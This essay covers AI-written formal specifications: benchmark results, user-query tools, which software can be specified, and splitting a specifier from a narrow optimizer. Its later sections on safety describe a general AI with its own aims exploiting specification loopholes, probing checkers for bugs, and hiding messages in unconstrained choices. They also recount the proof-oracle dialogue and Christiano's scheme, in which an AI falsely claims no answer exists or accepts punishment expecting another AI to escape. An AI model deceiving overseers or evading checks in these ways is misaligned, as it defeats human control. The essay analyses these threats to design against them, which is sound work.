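*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has the model write the postcondition in Lean in two forms. One is a plain statement of what makes an answer right, and the other is a function that Lean can run on test cases. A theorem states that the two forms agree on all valid inputs. An output counts as correct if it compiles and passes the tests, and if other language models approve it. These judges reject a postcondition that merely repeats an algorithm for computing the answer.

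The test set consists of 300 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Claude Opus 5 wrote an acceptable specification on the first attempt for 57.7% of them, and in at least one of four attempts for 81.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 29.8% and 59.7%. Wang, Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller open models by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the tests and the judges. Training raised the larger model's first-attempt rate from 4.5% to 65.7%, and the smaller model's from 0.2% to 58.6%, slightly above Claude Opus 5's.

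To discourage cheating, the researchers gave no reward for answers copied from the test cases. They then tested the models on Verina, a benchmark of 189 problems that scores each specification against an expert's. The larger model scored 84.5% on the first attempt, compared with 77.8% for Claude Opus 5, so it had learned more than how to satisfy the judges used in its training.

These results conflict on whether specifying is harder than programming. On the LeetCode problems, all seven of the general models that Wang, Yuan and colleagues tested did better at writing programs in Lean than at writing specifications. Claude Opus 5 scored 93.0% on programs and 57.7% on specifications. On Verina, all seven did better at specifications, and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.0% on programs and 77.8% on specifications. Part of the difference must come from what each benchmark requires of a specification.

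On Verina, GPT-5.6 Sol's first-attempt score for specifications rose from 42.1% to 85.1% when the prompt included test cases as examples of the desired behaviour.

### From contest problems to real software

A contest problem comes with a complete description. Its author has already decided what the answer should be for unusual inputs, given the range of every number, and stated facts such as "the array is sorted". The benchmarks therefore measure how well a model translates a description into logic, not whether it can find out what people want or how far a lift coasts after its motor stops.

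Research on operating systems comes closer to real software. *OSVBench* (2025) contains 245 tasks based on a small verified kernel called Hyperkernel. The model gets the C code of a kernel operation and has to describe the operation as a step of an abstract machine. Its specification counts as correct if the verifier gives the same result with it as with the reference specification on every test kernel. According to *BODHI* (2026), the best of twelve models succeeded on 55.1% of the tasks at the first attempt. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But here too, the code already contained someone's decisions about what the kernel should do.

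Lahiri reports that AI agents in a project called 3DGen wrote formal descriptions of data formats that real software uses, working from the English text of internet standards. A verified tool then turned these descriptions into programs that read the data safely. This worked for 20 formats, including the one that computers use to look up internet addresses. The committees behind those standards had spent years agreeing on every byte, so the agents started with a much more precise description than most software projects have.

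What software should do may depend on conventions that nobody wrote down for the programmer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with programs that are wrong only because they break a trade's conventions. In one, an aircraft part needs maintenance when it reaches its limit on either flying hours or flights, but the program waits until it reaches both limits. AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the errors, depending on how obscure the convention was. One program interpolated interest rates by a method not used in finance. All five reviews raised other complaints but judged the program correct.

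The paper describes these experiments as contrived, and they tested reviewing programs rather than writing specifications. Still, a model that doesn't recognize a broken convention in a program is unlikely to include that convention in a specification.

### Asking the user

Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, argues that intent has become the bottleneck in software. AI produces code faster than people can review it, and the code tends to look right whether or not it does what the user meant. Verification tools need a specification to check code against, and the specification is itself hard to check because there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

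He doesn't want everyone to write full specifications. A test case such as "[1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4]" is already a small formal specification, and it rules out one of the two readings of "remove duplicates". Projects that need more certainty can add postconditions, then proofs.

TiCoder, a system Lahiri developed with colleagues, obtains such tests by asking the user questions. It has a language model write several programs for a request and looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", some programs might return [2,2] for the lists [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], while others return [2]. TiCoder asks the user whether [2,2] is right. If the user says no, it discards the programs that return [2,2].

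In a study of TiCoder, a tool that asks users to approve or reject tests, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without the tool and 84% of the time with it. The study measured how well people judged programs, so it only indirectly supports the claim that questions lead to better specifications. The tests a user approves form a partial specification, and developers who had approved some were much better at recognizing a program that did what they wanted. The study was also small and used benchmark problems.

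TiCoder asks the user only about inputs on which the candidate programs disagree, so it never asks about an error that all of them share. A larger study wouldn't fix this. For the secret comparison, all sensible candidates return the same answers, so TiCoder would never ask about timing attacks.

### The world model returns

To write specifications for real software, an AI needs to represent what users want and where the code will run. It has to predict what each design would do in the world and choose one whose results people would accept. The specifier of van Lamsweerde's handbrake, for example, has to foresee that the air conditioner might release the brake.

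The same ability, applied to a system's own actions, is the planning that worries people about advanced AI. A specifier with this ability need not have any aims beyond writing a good specification. But anyone who hoped that formal specifications would give us excellent AI programmers that lack world models can't also have an AI write the specifications.

The specifier could ask people for what it doesn't know, but it would have to suspect that air conditioners or timing matter before asking about them.

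### A separate system for the specifications

One reply is to divide the work between two systems. A general model could talk to users and write the specification, and a narrow optimizer could turn it into fast code without any information about the code's purpose.

Keeping the specifier away from the code has a separate advantage. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models contest problems, each with a C program meant to solve it, without telling them whether the program was right. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification. Each model wrote a specification classified as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. The real share may be higher, because the researchers' automatic test couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's more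 complicated specifications, and they had switched off the models' reasoning mode.

The three models wrote 185 specifications that let a wrong program pass. Of these, 111 repeated the program's mistake, and the other 74 were too weak. So a model that reads the code may describe what the code does instead of what the user asked for.

On the 500 correct programs, hiding the code from the models lowered the share of specifications that the verifier accepted, from 18% when they saw the problem and the code to 9% when they saw the problem and the function's header. One reason is that the models had to supply loop invariants, which depend on the code. But users don't care about invariants, so the system that writes the program can supply them later. Wang, Yuan and colleagues already follow a similar order when they produce training data. They freeze the specification before a model writes the program,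 so that nobody can weaken it to make a faulty program pass.

The weak claim still holds under this division, because the optimizer needs no world model. The system as a whole still includes one, in the specifier. The division also doesn't help with clauses missing from the specification, because a narrow optimizer cannot detect them.

### A person who reviews the specification

The other reply is that a person could read the specification. Specifications are often much shorter than the code and proofs, so this might be feasible even when an AI writes thousands of lines a day.

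The evidence on how well people judge specifications is mixed. *SpecSyn* (2026) describes a user study in which 17 graduate students, all trained in the specification language, rated specifications for functions from 14 software projects. They rated the AI-written ones about as highly as the reference specifications. This shows that the students found them clear and plausible, but a specification can be clear and plausible and still be missing a clause.

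*STL* (2023) tested whether people can use formulas of temporal logic, which describe how a system may behave over time, to check that the system does what it should. It concluded that the formulas are not inherently easy for people to interpret, and that experts overestimate how easy they are.

The most informative review covered the 300 LeetCode problems in AuXSpec, whose specifications had already passed the tests and the AI judges. One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, compared each specification with the problem description. Together, this review and the attempts to prove that the two forms of the postcondition agreed found specification errors in 14 problems, and the reviewer found 12 of these. In nine of those 12, Lean had accepted a proof that the two forms agreed, because both contained the same misunderstanding.

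The reviewer missed two errors that the proof attempts exposed. One was a postcondition meant to require, for every position i in a list of length n, that condition A holds exactly when condition B does. The formula looked right to a careful reader, but Lean parsed it as "for every i, the statement 'if i is less than n, then A' holds exactly when B does". For a position beyond the end of the list, the inner statement is automatically true, so B would have to be true there as well. B was false there, so the specification rejected every possible answer.

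Wang, Yuan and colleagues also had two reviewers check 100 accepted specifications from their trained models. The reviewers found errors in ten, all of them missing conditions on the input, such as a guarantee that the answer fits into 32 bits. As in the search example, leaving out such a condition makes the specification too strong, so a correct program may fail verification, but the omission doesn't let incorrect programs pass.

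A skilled person who compares a specification with a written description will therefore catch most errors, including many that proofs miss. In real software, however, the description may also omit the clause that matters. The specification of the secret comparison is one sentence long, and a reviewer will find that it matches exactly what the customer ordered. Only someone who has heard of timing attacks will notice that it doesn't require the running time to be independent of the secret. A short specification makes the clauses it contains easier to check, but it doesn't show the reviewer which ones are missing.

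The optimizer itself could give reviewers some help. It looks for the fastest program that satisfies the specification, so it tends to find loopholes, and a person can look at the result. With GPT-4's specification for common elements, the optimizer would return a program that always outputs the empty list, and any user would see the problem at once. With the secret comparison, it would return a program that always gives the right answer, only faster, so the user would probably be pleased and miss the problem.

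## Which software can be specified, and what is gained by separating the specifier

Separating the specifier from a narrow optimizer helps only with software that somebody can specify. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, which began as a talk in late 2024, calls naturally specifiable systems "a tiny and very unrepresentative niche". Galois, a research company, verifies software for clients such as DARPA and AWS, so it has no commercial reason to make the niche look small.

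In the article's thought experiment, aliens will destroy humanity unless it produces a formally verified version of the C compiler GCC within a year. This would be extremely expensive, but people know how to do it, because Leroy's team has already verified a C compiler. If the aliens wanted a verified web browser instead, humanity would fail, because nobody can state formally what a web browser is.

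Galois's examples of software that suits formal specification are compilers, cryptographic libraries, microkernels and parsers (programs that read structured data). Their specifications use fairly simple mathematics and describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else. Designers and users agree on these specifications, which stay much the same when the system changes, such as when somebody adds an optimization to a compiler.

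Most other systems have plenty of descriptions, such as design documents, slides, tests, regulations and what only the team knows, but each covers only part of the system and they contradict one another. When Galois asks for the specification of a giant system, one client may offer a two-slide presentation and another 7,000 pages of requirements. If Galois then finds that the system departs from the document, the client may reply that it doesn't matter, or that they changed it six months ago. When Galois writes a proper specification with a client, it soon asks about situations the client has never considered. Research into the client's wishes can't answer these questions, because nobody has decided what the system should do in those situations.

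The PDF file format has been hard to specify, even though it has a published standard and many programs read it. Galois spent several years formalizing it for DARPA. Many PDF files break the standard, and users tend to blame the program when a file won't open. Every PDF reader therefore repairs faulty files, each a little differently. Galois could not classify most files in a large collection as either good or bad. Its finished specification matches neither what existing readers do nor what they ought to do.

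The small set of software that can be formally specified may grow. Galois concedes that kernels and compilers seem naturally suited to specification today only because researchers spent half a century developing ways to describe them.

### From cryptography to user interfaces

Cryptographic code is close to ideal for formal specification because a mathematical definition of the function exists before anyone writes the program, and the correct output is not a matter of taste. Dodds (2022), in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography*, reports that Galois verified several cryptographic systems for industrial use within five years. Even here, it is hard to explain what the proofs mean. According to Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, explaining the proofs of AWS's cryptographic library takes a page of 30 or 40 caveats. Such caveats tend to get lost within a company. The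 engineers simplify them, the chief technology officer hears only the results, and the press office announces that the system has no bugs.

Lossless compression, in which the original must come back intact, is almost as well suited. The standard fixes the file format, so a specification can state what a decompressor should return for every valid file. Agreeing on damaged files would be harder, as it was for PDF. A compressor is good if its output is small, which a program can measure by counting bytes. But no compressor can shrink every file. There are 65,536 two-byte files and only 257 shorter ones, and each compressed file can decompress to only one original, so at most 257 of the two-byte files can get shorter. A good compressor works best on the kinds of file that people have, and somebody has to choose samples that represent them. For photographs and music, compressors usually discard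 details that people won't notice, so the score depends on how the result looks or sounds to people.

The core of a database also has a specification that doesn't mention the outside world. Suppose an account holds 100 euros and two people try to withdraw 80 at the same moment. If both transactions read the balance before either changes it, both succeed and the bank pays out 160. A standard condition called serializability rules this out by requiring a result that the transactions could have produced by running one after the other. But enforcing this takes time, and for a counter of video views a slightly wrong total may be good enough. Whether to enforce consistency therefore depends on what the data are for. In *Avoiding Foolishness in Distributed Systems*, Galois describes the problem as figuring out when consistency is foolish and when it is necessary.

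Databases also show that separating the specifier from the optimizer can work on a large scale. An SQL query describes the records a user wants, such as all customers in Warsaw who owe more than 1,000 euros, but not how to find them. The database's optimizer chooses the method using statistics about the stored data, and it doesn't need any information about what a debt is. If few customers live in Warsaw, it may look up the city first and check the debts afterwards.

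Business systems are much harder to specify. A payroll program has to follow tax law, employment contracts and any promises the company made to its staff years ago. *The Specification Spectrum*, a 2026 post on Imperial College London's website, claims that a complete formal specification of a chaotic real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. It gives no measurements, but Galois's conversations with clients suggest the same.

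Business systems also keep changing. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, reported that about 70% of American spending on software in 1977 went to maintenance, which for him included improvements and adaptations as well as repairs. The forum post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* claims that many changes to ordinary software, perhaps most, alter its formal specification. A new tax rate might change one number in a payroll program's specification, while a new kind of parental leave might change dozens of clauses. Either way, the specifier has to find out what the law requires before the optimizer can start.

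Lehman still thought that people could divide any system until every module was an S-type program, one that a specification fully defines. In a blog post, Colyer (2020) calls this claim worth pondering. A payroll system, for example, contains modules that sort names or look up a figure in a tax table, and an optimizer could write them without knowing what a salary is. If Lehman was right, most of the world's code could be written within the closed domain. But whoever divides the system has to know the business and write a specification for each module.

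User interfaces are among the hardest programs to specify. Even a rule that looks easy to formalize, such as that "undo" restores the document to its state before the last edit, depends on what counts as the last edit. If somebody has just typed a sentence, it could be the sentence, a word or a single letter. If two people are working on the same document, it could be the other person's edit. Designers settle such questions by watching people use the program.

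Software that controls machines often has a specification, but only for a simplified world. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook (2025) describes looking into collision avoidance while working for Amazon's drone programme. The verified software was guaranteed to work only if both objects flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

### Partial and shared specifications

A specification doesn't have to cover everything a program does. Galois gives the example of Rust's borrow checker, which guarantees that programs written in the safe part of the language make no memory errors. This guarantee is as useful for a browser as for a compiler, and nobody has to ask clients whether they want it, because no client wants memory errors. In the lecture abstract *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?*, Dodds (2026) suggests that proofs that are easy to produce could eliminate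 entire classes of bugs and let people verify code as fast as AI writes it.

Partial specifications help much more with verifying software than with making programming a closed domain. If an optimizer only has to ensure that a program never corrupts memory, the fastest solution is a program that does nothing. Somebody still has to write a useful program, which takes the knowledge that a complete specification would have replaced.

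*The Specification Spectrum* recommends a range of partial specifications, from single test cases to general properties and types. Its sample property for sorting does not require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. With the strictest types, a programmer can declare that a function multiplies a matrix with three columns only by a matrix with three rows. The post claims that this completely removes the under-specification, but a function that always returned a zero matrix of the right size would also have the correct type.

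Sharing specifications is more promising for the optimizer. If a thousand products use the same encryption library, people write and review its specification once, and a thousand teams have a reason to notice a missing clause. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* argues that AI is making proofs abundant, so researchers should stop producing isolated verified systems. Dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of C exist, and proofs that rely on different ones are hard to combine, as the seL4 team found with CompCert. Galois wants a single extensible semantics for each major language and verified tools that translate old programs into other languages.

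Verified translation could bring a lot of ordinary software into the closed domain, because the old program serves as the specification. A company could move a forty-year-old payroll system into a modern language without anyone deciding what the system ought to do. But the translation would preserve every flaw in the old system, and the company would still need a specifier when the law next changed.

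The newer article sounds far more optimistic than the older one about the aliens, but they are compatible. The languages, compilers, operating systems and hardware that the newer article proposes to verify are mostly things people know how to specify. The older article predicts that once proofs are easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want."

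### Moving the choices to people

Specifications leave the world-dependent part of programming to the specifier, which can be a reason to use them for someone worried about powerful AI. People decide what the software should do, and the optimizer, which may be far better at its task than any person, works on a formal problem and returns a result that a checker can verify. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends this division, with the verifier checking the answer and a human checking the question.

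In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark applies the idea to neural networks by proposing that a powerful network write verified code, which is then deployed instead of the network. He reports that verified programs were written successfully 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His team is trying to produce a verified version of the messaging app Signal. Such an app's encryption falls within Galois's niche, but deciding when to notify the user does not.

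How much protection separating the specifier gives depends on the optimizer. A narrow one, like CryptOpt, has no representation of people and so can't make plans about them. The specification then only has to be good enough that the program is useful and safe to run.

A general model with aims of its own is more dangerous, because it knows about the world and might use the program to affect it. It may search for a program that satisfies the specification and still does damage, so the specification has to exclude every harmful program. The checker also has to be secure against a model that looks for its bugs. Tegmark and Omohundro stress that people can check a proof whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it. However, the AI could still hide a message in a choice that the specification leaves open, such as the order of the Smiths in a phone book that only has to be sorted by surname.

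### An oracle that only proves theorems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered an extreme version of this separation in a dialogue, Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is a system of axioms sufficient for nearly all ordinary mathematics. In the dialogue, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob keeps finding ways it could do harm, such as manipulating the person who reads the answers, and Alice keeps adding restrictions. She finally proposes an AI that only proves theorems chosen in advance. A checker reads each proof and outputs a single bit, valid or invalid, and thermite then destroys the checker.

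Bob agrees that this might work, but he considers it useless because people at MIRI rarely know exactly which theorem they want, and most of their work is thinking up the theorems. He estimates that if they had always had such a box, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own field would be ahead by perhaps a month. When Alice asks whether the box could also suggest theorems, Bob replies that this would again give the AI a rich channel for influencing people.

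Bob wants to know how the box would protect the world from other dangerous AIs, so he would not consider it useful if it only made every program twice as fast.

The single bit is less of a limit than it seems. One comment on the dialogue compares the box to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Engineers already use such solvers to check chip designs. Another comment points out that people can recover a whole answer by asking yes-or-no questions.

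Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described how to do this in the forum post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). Suppose the shortest valid answer is the string 101. A person asks in turn whether there is a valid answer of length 1 (no), length 2 (no) and length 3 (yes). The person then asks whether a valid answer of length 3 begins with 0 (no), with 10 (yes) and with 100 (no), which leaves 101. This takes about two questions per symbol, but Christiano mentions a cleverer method that needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long.

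A hostile AI that could pick any valid proof or program might pick one containing a threat or a hidden message. Requiring a unique answer removes that choice. If the question asks for the shortest valid answer, and the alphabetically first if several are equally short, only one string qualifies. An optimizer could likewise be required to return the alphabetically first of the fastest programs. The order in which a sorting program lists people named Smith could then no longer carry a message.

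The AI can't falsely claim to have an answer, because the checker accepts only valid ones, but it can falsely claim to have found none. It could deny that there is an answer of length 3 to steer people towards longer answers, where it has more to choose from. Christiano wanted to prevent this by destroying any AI that failed and releasing any that succeeded. He already worried that an AI might accept its punishment if it expected a later one to escape and reward it. After reading the comments, he added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

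A false "no" matters less for optimization than for Christiano's purposes. If the AI falsely claims that it can't find a faster program, people can keep the one they have and lose only speed. But if they then accept slower programs from it, the AI regains some of the freedom that the questions took away.

Another forum post, *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, argues that a box of this kind would help with AI alignment and lists 20 uses. It assumes that the oracle can turn a loosely stated problem into a formal specification by itself. A few of the uses start from nearly formal questions, such as finding the best chip in a formal design language. Another is to create a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest". Commenters objected that formalizing such questions is the hard part and takes more than a theorem prover. The author replied that the list was not meant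 to be practical, and estimated that two or three of the uses would work with systems built before the singularity.

Bob's argument is persuasive wherever choosing the theorem is most of the work, as it is for browsers and payroll systems. For code that multiplies large integers, people have known the theorem for decades but have lacked a fast program or the proof.

Some of the software that people can specify would also help with Bob's problem. *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* (2026), an unofficial digest of Dodds's lecture, describes a plan to run AI agents inside a verified permission system, on a verified operating system and verified hardware. Nobody has built this, and it may not be feasible. If it worked, theorems that people chose in advance would help contain AIs that do much more than prove theorems.

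### Cost and competition

Separating the specifier is worth more when finding out what the software should do is a small part of the work. An optimizer that did everything else instantly would make a project 2.5 times as fast if this part took 40% of the effort, but only 1.25 times as fast if it took 80%. Nobody seems to have measured the real share, and it must differ widely between an encryption library and a payroll system.

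A general model that also writes the specification has no such limit, so companies have a reason to give it the whole job, and people are already working on this. Galois' *technology with real-world impact* lists a project to generate specifications automatically from unstructured documents. Sergey (2026) describes ways to find faults in Lean specifications written by language models, and reports that testing the specifications on many generated inputs worked surprisingly well.

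Benjamin Congdon wrote in December 2025 that he would like to start from a description in English, have it turned into several models in the specification language TLA+, and prove only the most critical components correct. People would write only the English and could review the formal models, but Congdon worries that few know enough to find the flaws in them. He quotes Hillel Wayne, a proponent of TLA+, who thinks all the world's TLA+ experts would probably fit in a large school bus.

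Keeping people as specifiers while an AI does the proof has another drawback. According to the digest of Dodds's lecture, an audience member observed that people improve a specification while working on the proof. If the proof is suspiciously easy, the specification is probably too weak, and if it's impossible, the specification probably doesn't match the code. The seL4 team, for example, kept changing its abstract specification during the proof. A person who leaves the proof to an AI misses these clues unless the AI reports them.

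Customers may not insist on the separation either. Galois has found that many developers see almost no value in fewer bugs, because they have already allowed for the bugs they have. This was true even of one company that makes high-assurance systems, though it did care about compliance testing, which burdened its engineers heavily, because it couldn't sell its product without it.

A regulator might keep the specifier separate where customers wouldn't, by requiring a person to review and sign each specification. This would take little work for an encryption library, since the specification seldom changes and thousands of products can share it. A payroll company would need a new signature after every change in tax law, and a competitor whose AI read the new law and updated the specification by itself would finish first.
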